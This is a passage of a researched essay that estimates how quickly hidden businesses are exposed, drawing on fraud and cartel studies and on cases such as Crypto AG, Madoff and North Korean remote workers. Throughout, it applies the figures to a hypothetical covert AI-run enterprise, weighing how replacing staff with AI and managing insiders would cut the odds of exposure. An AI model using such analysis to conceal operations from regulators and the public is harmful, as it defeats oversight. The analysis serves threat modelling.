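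Hagen also argues that if 6,700 people could hide the Tuskegee study for 40 years, we cannot dismiss a theory about a conspiracy of similar size and age just because nobody has exposed it. This argument is weaker than Coady's points. One success shows that secrecy on this scale is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it happens. Hagen also acknowledges that the 6,700 figure is far too high and that the study was in the medical literature all along.

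Ross argues that the objection "somebody would have talked" has little force against a small group that never needs to add members. Keeley had replied that small plots grow because the conspirators must bring in everyone who investigates them, but Ross answers that conspirators can mislead investigators instead. A covert enterprise may still have to let more people in as it expands.

### What survives of Grimes's argument

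Grimes's main conclusion holds up for the enormous conspiracies he tested. Even at a tenth of his lowest leak rate, a secret known to 400,000 people would be 95% likely to come out within about 18 years. Hagen doubts that so many people would have to know, but agrees that a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, all else being equal.

Chris Bauch, the journal editor who handled the paper, defended it in the nmrqip discussion. He said the results relied on the constant-size version, the mistake in the shrinking versions had understated the risk, and three estimates of *p* were better than none. Grimes later tested his conclusions with leak rates that varied a hundredfold, and found that a conspiracy lasts for an appreciable time only if both the leak rate and the number of people are small. He also noted that outsiders might uncover a plot without a leak, which would make the real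 risk higher than in his model.

Grimes's answer to the headcount problem does not apply so well to a private company. Critics say an organisation can divide up its work so that few members know the secret. Grimes replies that this fails for a scientific hoax, because other scientists check the results and would either find the fraud or have to join it. Nobody checks a private company's management in this way, which means far fewer people may know its secret than work there. Grimes says that only people with adequate knowledge of the deception should count towards *N*.

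The model is sound enough to use, but his leak rates are too uncertain. For 100 people over five years, the PRISM figure gives a 0.2% risk, while the FBI figure, based on the 28 hair analysts, gives about 89%. Frauds and cartels are a better source of estimates, because they are businesses and because researchers have tried to work out how many were never caught.

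## How often business secrets are exposed, and by whom

Corporate frauds and price-fixing cartels are the closest things to a covert AI enterprise that researchers have counted in large numbers. In both, a few people inside an ordinary-looking business hide something that outsiders would act on if they knew. Researchers have also recorded who exposed them and how long they stayed secret.

### Who exposes fraud in large companies

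Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom. They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders brought between 1996 and 2004, kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that looked frivolous. The frauds are "alleged" because companies almost always settle such suits before a verdict.

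The researchers searched the news coverage of each case, an average of about 800 articles. The person the press called the whistleblower was sometimes not the first to expose the case. Sherron Watkins became famous for raising the alarm inside Enron, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the fraud.

In 64 of the 216 cases the company exposed itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. Its shares come from the full list in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), except where the study gives more exact figures. The last column is a judgement about which of these people would also watch a private company with no outside shareholders, as a covert enterprise would probably be.

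| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Would they watch a private company? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Yes |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | No |
| Financial analysts | 14% | Rarely |
| Journalists | 13% | Yes |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Yes, in regulated industries |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Yes, if it needs an audit |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator | 7% | Rarely |
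| Clients and competitors | 5% | Yes |
| Shareholders | 3% | No |
| Law firms that sue for shareholders | 3% | No |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. Financial rewards make them more likely to expose fraud. American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30% of the money it recovers, and such fraud is common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of the rest.

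Those who spoke up often suffered for it. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

The share for employees may be too low, because some of the journalists and short sellers could have had secret tips from insiders. Dyck and colleagues credited the press only when the article cited no source, not even an anonymous one, but they concede that they cannot rule out such tips.

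### How much fraud nobody finds

The frauds in that study all came out, so they have the same selection bias as Grimes's three cases. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, gave the same researchers a way around this bias. Andersen had audited Enron, and when Enron's false accounts came to light in late 2001, all of Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, came under suspicion. They all had to find new auditors, who had every reason to look for problems Andersen had missed, and journalists and short sellers were looking for another fraud like Enron's.

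Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had used other auditors. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came out between then and the end of 2003. The estimate needs two assumptions:

1. Before the collapse, fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere.
2. The extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients.

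If both hold, the calculation is a single division:

*share of fraud found in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients*

Suppose investigators find fraud at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of former Andersen clients. The true rate is then 6% in both groups, and investigators normally find only a third of the fraud.

The real results ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors detected to 52% for cases where the SEC took action. The researchers' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They conclude that about one in ten large listed companies commits securities fraud in an average year.

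The first assumption looks sound. Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely fraud in the three years before Andersen collapsed. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed fraud from 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, because some frauds probably went undetected even under this scrutiny. If so, normal scrutiny finds fewer than a third of frauds.

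The study does not give a yearly rate, but its dates allow a rough estimate. If a third of frauds are exposed within 25 months at a steady rate, each fraud has about a 17% chance of exposure per year. That rate would fall later if the remaining frauds are better hidden, and Dyck and colleagues treat one-third as the share that is ever exposed.

### Frauds against an employer

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases of people using their jobs to cheat their employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

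Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, and people outside the organisation, mostly customers and suppliers, gave 34%. Many of the rest were anonymous. Confessions exposed only 1% of the frauds.

The median fraud lasted 12 months. A third ended within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. Higher-ranking people's frauds lasted longer, with a median of eight months for ordinary employees, 14 months for managers and 23 months for owners or executives. Owners and executives are most like the people who would run a covert enterprise.

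These figures probably overstate how quickly a covert enterprise would be exposed, because the employer in the survey is the victim and usually wants to know. Whistleblowers who bypassed the formal reporting channels most often went to their direct supervisor, and after discovery the organisation or its investigators alerted the media in only 1% of cases. In a covert enterprise, a clerk who reported something odd to a supervisor might be telling the people, or the AI, that wanted to hide it, and the secret would come out only if the clerk told someone outside.

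### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. It resembles a covert enterprise more closely than embezzlement does, because the managers themselves keep the secret and the victims are outside the companies. Most studies find that cartels discovered by authorities had lasted five to seven years on average, according to Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*.

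Economists use those durations to make estimates about cartels in general. The usual method, which Bryant and Eckard introduced in 1991, assumes that new cartels form at random and that each existing one has the same chance, λ, of ending in any given year. The average cartel then lasts 1/λ years, so an average life of six years implies that about 17% end each year. Many short-lived cartels and few old ones indicate a high λ.

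*Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) used this method and reviewed earlier estimates. The table combines its figures with those of Harrington and Wei.

| Cartels | Method | Yearly estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961–88 | Length of life | 13–17% |
| European Commission cases, 1969–2007 | Length of life | About 13% |
| More than 20 developing countries, 1995–2013 | Length of life | 24% |
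| Spain, 2011–18 | Length of life | 10.7% |
| European Commission cases, 1985–2009 | Repeat offenders | Mostly 10–20% |
| United States, 1970–2009 | Statistical model of the chance of punishment | 9–23% |

Authorities want to know the probability of detection because a fine deters only if it is large enough to offset the chance of never paying it. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026) applies the birth-and-death method to Peru for that reason.

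Many lawyers and economists have read the first four rows as the chance of being caught. Harrington and Wei show that this is a mistake, one that Harrington admits to having made too. A cartel can also end because its members quarrel or the market changes. If *k* is the yearly chance of such a collapse and *q* the yearly chance of discovery, the data on durations reveal only the chance that a cartel survives both:

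*chance of surviving a year = (1 − k) × (1 − q)*

Very different chances of collapse and discovery can lead to the same share of cartels ending each year. That share is about 17% if the yearly chance of collapse is 10% and the chance of discovery is 8%, or if those chances are 2% and 15.5%. If nobody discovers a cartel after it has collapsed, the authorities eventually catch 42% of cartels in the first case and 88% in the second.

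Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both, so the annual chance of discovery is at most 17%. They also found that studying only discovered cartels distorts the estimate of their average duration only modestly, because many undiscovered cartels break up and so do not necessarily last longer.

The repeat-offender estimate comes from a technique that ecologists use to count animals. In its simplest form, they catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch another 50. If ten of those are marked, marked fish make up about a fifth of the population, so the population is about 500. Ormosi's *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) treats a convicted company as a marked fish and looks at how often the authorities catch it again. He concludes that they discover less than a fifth of the companies that join cartels. But a company that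 isn't caught again may have become honest or may be hiding better, and this method can't distinguish between the two.

### Sparing the first member to confess

A leniency programme offers full immunity from fines to the first cartel member that confesses and helps the authorities convict the others, so each member has a reason to confess before its partners do. A company that expects a €100 million fine and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a partner will confess first stands to lose €20 million on average by waiting. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, reports that 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in its competition database now have such a programme.

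A large share of recent European cartel cases began with a confession. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* reports that all three British cartel cases in 2025, and two of the European Commission's three, began with an application for immunity or leniency. One company avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion in a car battery cartel case.

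It is harder to show that leniency programmes cause cartel members to defect, because some may confess only to what investigators were about to find. Brenner (2009) studied 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003, and found that investigations became about a year and a half shorter after the EU introduced leniency in 1996, but that the number of cartels detected did not rise. Self-reports increased after a 2002 reform clarified who would get full immunity. Park and colleagues concluded that leniency had raised the chance of detection in the United States. Ormosi thought that cooperation between European and American authorities had done more than leniency to increase detection.

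Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of leniency because the researcher decides which groups can confess in exchange for it. Students playing competing firms generally expose more cartels when they have this option. In one experiment this happened even though nobody else could have detected the cartel, so distrust among the members was enough to expose it. However, the cartels that survive may be more stable.

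In 2020, during the pandemic, surprise inspections fell by 64% and leniency applications by 46%, according to the OECD. This suggests that companies saw less need to confess when inspections were rarer, but the pandemic disrupted much else, so the link is uncertain. Applications recovered to 383 in 2023, the highest number since 2016 (OECD, 2025), and fell by 20% the following year.

A covert enterprise would be less exposed to this kind of race. Cartel members are rival companies with their own lawyers and profits to protect. Research on 132 European cartels found that confession was more likely when the members differed more from one another, and that ringleaders became less likely to confess as the expected fine rose. The core group of a covert enterprise would all be ringleaders, and there is no leniency programme for hiding the owner of a company. The enterprise's directors and lawyers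 are more like ordinary cartel members, since they have separate interests and information to trade.

### From these figures to a leak rate

Of these sources, only the fraud examiners' survey records how many people were in on the secret. Half of the frauds last less than 12 months, so at a steady rate the chance of exposure is about 50% a year. If *N* people shared the secret and each was equally likely to give it away, independently of the others, the rate per person would be:

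*p = 1 − (1 − yearly chance of exposure)^(1/N)*

| People who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration | Rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 12 months | 50% |
| Two | 18% | 12 months | 29% |
| Three or more (calculated for three) | 31% | 12 months | 21% |

The third column contradicts the model, because the median duration is the same however many people commit the fraud. If every accomplice added the same risk, frauds by two people would last about six months and frauds by three about four. ACFE suggests that people who work together find it easier to get around an organisation's controls, which may offset the added risk of a leak. But the simplest explanation is that people who commit fraud seldom expose it.

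A better leak rate counts only disclosures by people who know the secret. A 50% yearly chance of exposure corresponds to a rate of about 0.69 exposures per year of fraud. Confessions account for 1% of exposures, or about 0.007 a year. If groups of three or more perpetrators have four members on average, the average fraud has about two perpetrators, so each confesses at a rate of roughly 0.3% a year.

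This rate may be too low, because an accomplice who reports the others could appear in the survey as an employee with a tip. Employee tips exposed 24% of the frauds (55% of 43%). If accomplices had given all these tips, the rate would be about 8%. That is certainly too high, since most of these employees were probably innocent colleagues.

Both figures also leave out frauds that nobody found. If there are twice as many of these as discovered frauds, as in the Andersen study, and they last as long, the range falls to between 0.1% and 3%.

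The number of insiders in company frauds and cartels is unknown, so the next table assumes 20 for each. Assuming 10 instead would double the rates, and 50 would reduce them by 60%.

| Secret | Yearly chance that it ends | People who know | Rate if insiders cause every exposure | Rate for disclosures by insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against an employer | 50% | About 2 | 28% | 0.1–8% |
| Fraud by a large company | 17% | 20, assumed | 1% | 0.1% |
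| Cartel | 17% at most | 20, assumed | 0.9% at most | 0.8% at most |

The last column uses the share of company frauds that employees exposed (12% of all 216) and the share of British and European cartel cases in 2025 that began with a confession (five of six). The cartel figure is the weakest because it counts every cartel that ended as discovered, takes the share of confessions from only six cases, and counts a company's decision as one person's. The company figure assumes that the employees who spoke up were among the 20 who knew, although some had stumbled on the fraud while doing their work.

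A leak rate of 0.1% to 1% per person per year is therefore a reasonable range for a hidden business, though it could reach a few per cent if the people involved are careless or badly treated. Even 0.1% is about 250 times the rate Grimes used as his best case for secrecy. At 0.1%, a group of 20 has about a 10% chance of a leak over five years if nobody is replaced.

Another weakness of the comparison is that frauds and cartels take money from people, some of whom eventually notice, whereas a covert business that sells good products at fair prices has no obvious victim. An employee who learns its secret may see no wrong to report. However, a secret AI is much more newsworthy than a padded expense claim, which could make people more likely to reveal it.

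### Exposure without an insider

An outsider can start with a suspicion and check it against records. Some of the analysts and short sellers in the whistleblower study worked through financial reports and found numbers that didn't make sense. Regulators came across fraud while using their powers to inspect something else. In cartel cases, customers may complain about strange price movements, and the OECD recommends that authorities search public procurement data for signs of collusion rather than wait for a confession.

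Large secrets attract more of this attention. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the share exposed by journalists rose from 13% to 24%. Access to inside information made people more likely to expose a fraud in the unweighted results, but not in the weighted ones. The researchers infer that the effort of investigating deters people only when the reward is small.

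The share of risk from outsiders matters because replacing staff with AI cannot remove it. The whistleblower study has to be adjusted for a private company, since short sellers, analysts, shareholders, their lawyers and the SEC would have little reason to investigate one. Excluding the cases they exposed leaves 58.5% of the 152. Journalists, industry regulators, clients and competitors exposed 53% of the remaining cases, and employees and auditors exposed the rest. If the 64 companies that exposed themselves are also counted as exposure from inside, the outsiders' share falls to 31%.

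In the fraud examiners' survey, outsiders gave 34% of tips, which is a similar share. Outsiders exposed only one in six recent European cartels, but leniency programmes are designed to get insiders to confess. Reducing headcount would therefore probably leave between a third and a half of the risk of exposure in place. The share would be higher for a company that needs an audit, because it would still have an auditor however many employees AI replaced.

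Suppose a hidden business has a 17% chance of being exposed each year, which adds up to a 61% chance over five years. If AI removed all the risk from insiders and nothing else changed, the five-year chance would fall to 27% if outsiders account for a third of the original risk, or 37% if they account for half.

The risks of exposure by insiders and by outsiders are partly linked. With fewer insiders, fewer people can confirm a reporter's suspicion or hand over documents once an inquiry begins, so some outside investigations would fail. But the number of customers, competitors and regulators grows with sales, whether the company has 50 employees or 5,000.

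## Hidden businesses that lasted, and how they ended

The figures on frauds and cartels give the odds of exposure, but they don't show what happens inside a hidden business between the first rumour and the end. Journalists, prosecutors and parliaments have documented five such businesses in enough detail to trace those events. Each hid its owner, its clients or the true nature of its work for years. They are not a random sample, since all five lasted and were eventually exposed.

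Exposure has three stages. A *suspicion* is a doubt that somebody holds or passes on privately. A *published allegation* is a public claim that doesn't settle the matter. *Proof* is a document, confession or official finding that nobody can credibly deny. All five businesses kept operating for more than a year after the first published allegation.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company and built weaknesses into the machines so that they could read the messages. The CIA bought out the BND in the early 1990s and continued alone until 2018. Miller (2020) revealed this in *The intelligence coup of the century*, using a classified CIA history of the operation and a parallel German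 account.

The company had about 180 employees in the late 1960s and more than 250 by the mid-1970s. When the agencies took over, only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's role, according to Miller's article, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two specialists who advised the journalists, identifies the other insiders, some only by code name. About a dozen people in the company knew or very probably knew at some point, mainly the founder, the chief executives and a few senior technical staff. Probably no more than five of them worked there at the same time.

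Neither the law firm nor the trust company that stood between the company and its real owners knew about the CIA. The Liechtenstein law firm, which held the company on paper, believed a German trust company owned it, and the trust company believed it was acting for a German government property office. Still, German intelligence officials recalled that the law firm's annual fee was "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance". If anyone asked too many questions, the engineering company Siemens was ready to pose as the owner.

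The engineers were the hardest people to deceive, because they could test the product. Management kept replacing their designs with weaker ones from outside and told them these came from consultants at Siemens. One engineer, Jürg Spörndli, worked out that an attacker could break a machine with just 100 characters of known text. When the company hired another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, in 1978, officials at the NSA, the CIA's code-breaking partner, warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read messages encrypted with it. Managers noticed only after it was in 50 machines, and they sold those to banks to keep them away from governments.

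The chief executive eventually told some researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government had imposed limits, and largely stopped asking questions. This half-truth worked better than the cover story had. The pay was also good, the perks included a small sailboat on the lake, and Spörndli stayed for 16 years.

At least two people who knew the secret told others. In 1977 the head of research, Peter Frutiger, went to the Swiss federal police through army contacts and told them that German and American intelligence organisations owned the company and rigged its exports. *Affaire Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (the Délégation des Commissions de gestion), traces what followed. The police asked army experts to examine a suspect machine, but it took them until 1982 to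 obtain one. A year later the experts reported that they could neither prove the manipulation nor rule it out. A later research chief, Mickie Grützmann, told his family about the CIA. According to the podcast Malicious Life, they thought he had been drinking and was making it up.

If four insiders knew at any one time over the 48 years, the two disclosures occurred in 192 person-years, a rate of about 1% per person per year. That is at the top of the range estimated from frauds and cartels. Neither disclosure exposed the company, so although insiders talked at an ordinary rate, the chance that anyone would act on what they said was very low.

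The most serious crisis came from Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, who did not know its secret. Iran arrested him in March 1992 and held him for nine months. The BND secretly paid the $1 million for his release because the White House refused to let the CIA contribute. Bühler came home traumatised and suspicious, and the company fired him, although the agencies would have preferred to keep him close. He found Frutiger, ignored a non-disclosure agreement, and in March 1994 said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company.

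The Swiss police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the firm, including board members. Only two could say anything concrete about rigged machines, and the rest had heard rumours. The police traced the owners only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein and closed the inquiry in 1995 without an answer. Swiss foreign intelligence had known the answer since the autumn of 1993. Its chief told at most one or two colleagues and did not tell the police. No defence minister heard of it until August 2019.

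In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* published stronger evidence, the minutes of a 1975 meeting that an NSA employee had attended posing as a consultant. The company's chief executive called the allegations "pure invention" and blamed disgruntled employees. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran, which had arrested Bühler, resumed buying almost at once. A 1998 article described the rigging incorrectly, which made it easier to deny. When the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought much of the business in 2018, he dismissed the stories as "just rumors", partly because so many governments were still customers.

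By then online encryption had destroyed most of the demand for such machines, and the CIA sold the company because it was no longer worth much to the agency. Proof came two years later from the owners' own files, 43 years after Frutiger went to the police and 26 years after Bühler appeared on television. Even then there was little outcry. Swissinfo reported that the governments whose messages the agencies had read stayed quiet because commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence.

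### The CIA's airlines

The CIA also owned airlines, which had far more staff and a much weaker cover. The biggest, Air America, began as an airline in China that the agency bought in 1950 to keep the planes from the Communists. At its peak it directly employed more than 5,000 people, and the whole group of air companies employed more than 8,000, according to the CIA's *Air America, Inc* (1989), a memorandum for Congress.

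As cover, Air America ran a real business carrying passengers and freight between Hong Kong, Taipei and Tokyo, because a company that flew only for the CIA had no standing as an airline. To satisfy foreign investment rules, Chinese business interests ostensibly held 60% of the shares and gave the CIA deeds of trust for them. These nominees must have known that somebody else was the owner.

Nobody has published a count of the employees who knew. The Senate Select Committee that investigated American intelligence in 1975 and 1976 found that the CIA staffed its larger companies with its own personnel and "cleared commercial employees", who had passed a security check. Air America's crews commonly called the CIA "the customer", so many of them knew or guessed. Official denial kept the arrangement going more than employees' ignorance did.

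A secret employer also has obligations it cannot meet openly. When four American airmen died in the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the CIA had to improvise payments to their families. The next year it created a group of insurance companies to pay pensions and death benefits without revealing their source. The same companies held back part of some agents' salaries, because sudden wealth would attract attention. A covert AI enterprise with thousands of staff would face similar claims from widows and injured workers, though ordinary commercial insurance could cover most of them.

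In 1964 an official responsible for a separate group of CIA security companies complained of an "ostrich policy" towards poor cover and wrote that the exposés in books and newspapers were largely true. By 1970 the American press was describing Air America's work for the CIA. In 1971 the *New York Times* printed a secret government memorandum that identified the airline's parent operation as CIA property. The memorandum was among the Pentagon Papers, a leaked study of the Vietnam War.

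Publicity contributed to the end of two smaller airlines, Southern Air Transport, which the CIA sold, and Intermountain Aviation, which it liquidated. Air America kept flying until the war was ending. The CIA sold Air America's maintenance company in January 1975 and then disposed of the rest, at least four years after the press had identified the CIA as the owner. Air America's main customer was the US government, which had no reason to leave because of the news.

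### Bernard Madoff's fund

Bernard Madoff hid a fraudulent investment business inside his respected New York share-dealing firm, without the backing of an intelligence service. The firm had roughly 200 employees, and Madoff had chaired the Nasdaq stock market. A small group on a separate floor ran the investment business, which bought no shares. It paid departing clients with new clients' deposits and sent everyone invented statements. Madoff said the fraud began in the early 1990s, but his chief assistant dated it to the 1970s or earlier. By the end, clients believed they owned about $65 billion.

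Fifteen people, including Madoff, were convicted or pleaded guilty. Several admitted to false records or tax offences but denied knowing that the trades were fake, so probably fewer than fifteen knew the whole truth. The accountant who signed the audits worked from a tiny suburban office and had told his professional body that he did no audits.

Madoff used money to keep the others quiet, though this nearly failed. In 2006, two programmers who produced the false records withdrew their own savings and told him they would no longer do the work. He told his assistant to pay them whatever it took. They accepted a raise of almost 25% and a bonus of about $60,000 each, and the fraud continued for another two years.

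The best-known warnings came from Harry Markopolos, an analyst in Boston whose employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. He concluded within hours that the returns were impossible, because Madoff reported gains almost every month whatever the market did, and the strategy would have required more stock options than existed. He wrote to the SEC in 2000 and several times afterwards. *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, his memorandum of November 2005, listed about 30 warning signs. Two financial publications also printed sceptical articles about Madoff in May 2001.

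The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff never confirmed the trades with an independent party. In 2006 Madoff gave them his account number at the central depository for American shares. He expected them to discover within days that the account was almost empty, but they did not follow up.

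The fraud ended because Madoff ran out of money, not because of Markopolos or the programmers. During the 2008 financial crisis, clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion that he did not have. He confessed to his sons that December, they reported him through a lawyer, and the FBI arrested him the next morning. A covert business with real products would not run out of money in this way, so it would avoid one of the surest causes of a fraud's exposure.

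### Mossack Fonseca

Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose clerk sat on the boards of almost 11,000 companies, operated openly but hid its clients. The firm was founded in 1977 and grew to more than 500 employees in over 40 offices, and for nearly four decades most of its information did not leak.

One reason is that most employees handled a piece of routine and usually lawful paperwork for another lawyer or bank. The firm often did not know who the real owners were. In 2015, an internal check found that it could identify them for only 204 of its 14,086 companies in the Seychelles. Employees could still reveal which bank or lawyer had ordered a company, and an investigator could continue from there, but they could not reveal names that the firm had never asked for.

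The firm had warnings. German tax authorities bought a smaller set of its records, and in December 2014 the magazine *Vice* published a long article on the firm's work for dictators' associates. Around the same time, an anonymous source offered documents to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The files covered 214,488 companies, trusts and foundations. Newspapers began publishing in April 2016, clients left, and the firm announced its closure in March 2018.

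One person with access to a shared archive thus did more damage than hundreds of employees had done by talking over 39 years. The leak formula has no term for how much a leaker takes, so that person counts as one leaker among many. Digital files have greatly increased how much one leaker can take.

The investigation is also evidence that large groups can keep a secret. More than 370 journalists in nearly 80 countries worked on the files for about a year before publication, and the story stayed secret until they began sending questions to the people in it. If each journalist had a 1% chance of leaking it per year, the chance of at least one leak would have been 98%. At 0.1%, it would have been 31%. But the journalists had a common purpose and a fixed date after which everyone could talk, and the members of a covert enterprise would have no such date.

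Despite the public evidence, a Panamanian judge acquitted all 28 defendants in the main money-laundering case in June 2024, including the surviving founder, Jürgen Mossack. The judge found that prosecutors had not shown that the electronic evidence was authentic and complete.

### North Korea's remote workers

The recent case closest to a covert AI enterprise is a network of North Korean programmers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. They send most of their pay to their government, which is under international sanctions. United Nations experts estimated in 2024 that about 3,000 of them worked abroad and another 1,000 in North Korea, and that together they earned $250 million to $600 million a year.

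According to a US indictment of December 2024, two North Korean front companies, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia, employed at least 130 programmers and brought in at least $88 million over about six years. All the programmers knew whom they worked for. The North Korean government kept them silent through on-site supervisors and its power over their families at home, a power no private employer has.

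The US Treasury had publicly named and sanctioned both companies in September 2018, but according to the indictment they continued operating for another four and a half years, until March 2023. The sanctions did not stop them because employers never saw the companies' names, only a CV, a face on a video call and the stolen identity of a real American.

The network also needs people in the countries where it sells. Someone has to receive the employer's laptop and keep it online at a local address. Christina Chapman did this from her home in Arizona for workers at 309 American companies. Investigators found more than 90 laptops there, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. A month earlier the Justice Department had announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. It also charged people who had set up American front companies and created websites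 and bank accounts for them. In February 2026 a court sentenced a Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, to five years for supplying false identities and running laptop farms.

Employers noticed odd logins or malicious software, and investigators then traced the laptops and payments to the helpers. Programmers telling others about the schemes played little part in exposing them. KnowBe4, an American security company, hired one such worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, and caught him when his new laptop began loading malware. AI has since made the work easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers seemed unable to program or write professional English without its models, yet they kept their jobs.

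### How a business survives an allegation

| Business | People | Who knew | First published allegation | Proof | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 180 to over 250 | About a dozen insiders over time, plus officials in several countries | 1994 | 2020 | Falling demand; sold in 2018 |
| Air America group | Over 8,000 at its peak | No count; many crew members knew or guessed | By 1970 | 1971 | End of the Vietnam War, 1975 |
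| Madoff's firm | About 200 | Probably fewer than 15 | 2001 | 2008 | Clients' withdrawals, then a confession |
| Mossack Fonseca | Over 500 | A few people for each client | 2014 | 2016 | Loss of clients; closed in 2018 |
| The two Silverstar companies | At least 130 | All the programmers | 2018 | None in court; helpers of similar groups have pleaded guilty | Unclear; the charges cover work up to 2023 |

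Only Madoff's business ended soon after its secret was proved. Mossack Fonseca lasted almost two years after proof came out and Air America about four, while Crypto AG no longer existed by then. The dates in the table are approximate, since an allegation can start as a hint in a trade magazine, but changing them by a year or two would not affect this pattern.

An allegation has an effect only if it reaches someone who can act on it and wants to. Iran needed cipher machines and had few better suppliers. Madoff's investors liked their returns, and some who suspected him thought he was cheating other people for his investors' benefit. The customers of a covert AI enterprise might react the same way if a newspaper claimed that their cheap batteries came from a secret AI. Competitors, tax offices and intelligence services would have more reason to investigate.

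It is also easy to attribute an accusation to resentment or rivalry when the accuser has lost a job at the company, as Frutiger and Bühler had at Crypto AG, or works for a competitor, as Markopolos did when he accused Madoff. None of the three could produce the ownership papers or trading records. The Mossack Fonseca source was anonymous, but that hardly mattered because the documents could be checked against public registers and court files.

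Official inquiries could fail to expose a hidden business and even help it. In 1997 the Swiss police gave Crypto AG, at its request, a letter summarising their fruitless investigation. Madoff could tell nervous clients that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud. A covert enterprise that survived one clumsy investigation might therefore be safer afterwards, unless the investigators had kept evidence that somebody later understood.

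### What a private group would lack

Three of the five businesses belonged to states, and a private group could not get much of the protection they had. In the 1990s Crypto AG would have gone bankrupt without money from the US government. When a CIA security company appeared to break a law against hiring private detectives for federal work, the agency's general counsel said in 1964 that the CIA's special spending powers allowed the arrangement. The Swiss oversight committee concluded that Swiss intelligence could lawfully use a Swiss company together with a foreign service to spy abroad. A private group that lied to a bank or a tax office could not expect legal opinions like these in its favor.

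States also keep one another's secrets. British, Swedish and Swiss intelligence officials knew about Crypto AG, and they had reason to stay silent because they benefited, or hoped to benefit, from the decrypted messages. If these officials discovered a private group with an AI far ahead of their own, they would be more likely to seize the AI, or at least demand a share.

Governments can also remove records that would expose a hidden business. In the early 1980s the NSA removed letters between Crypto AG's founder and an American code-breaker from a library, and a CIA officer spent several days taking incriminating papers from the founder's office, with his permission. Company law was also more lenient then. Crypto AG's owners held bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so their names didn't appear on a register. Under the international standard, countries should no longer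 allow new bearer shares.

Madoff is the best evidence that a private group can manage without any of this. He lasted at least 16 years with a good reputation, a handful of well-paid accomplices and regulators who failed to make a telephone call that could have exposed him. But nobody could inspect what he sold. Crypto AG's customers could open its machines, and several found the weaknesses. A group that sells batteries and drugs would have to withstand the same kind of inspection by people who want to know how it made its products.

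A large disadvantage of state ownership is that it adds people and written records. Officials in two agencies wrote histories of Crypto AG for their colleagues, and those histories became the proof that the agencies had secretly owned it. A private core group would not need to write a history, but its AI would probably keep logs of its instructions and the companies it ran. A single member with access to those logs could copy them all, as someone did with Mossack Fonseca's files.

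## What makes an insider of an AI enterprise speak

Peter Frutiger, a research chief at Crypto AG, told the Swiss police who owned the company. Jürg Spörndli, an engineer there, worked out how weak its machines were and stayed for 16 years. An average leak rate doesn't show such differences between people. A covert AI enterprise would try to keep its members' leak rate well below the average through whom it chose, how it paid them and what it told them.

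### What whistleblowers say moved them

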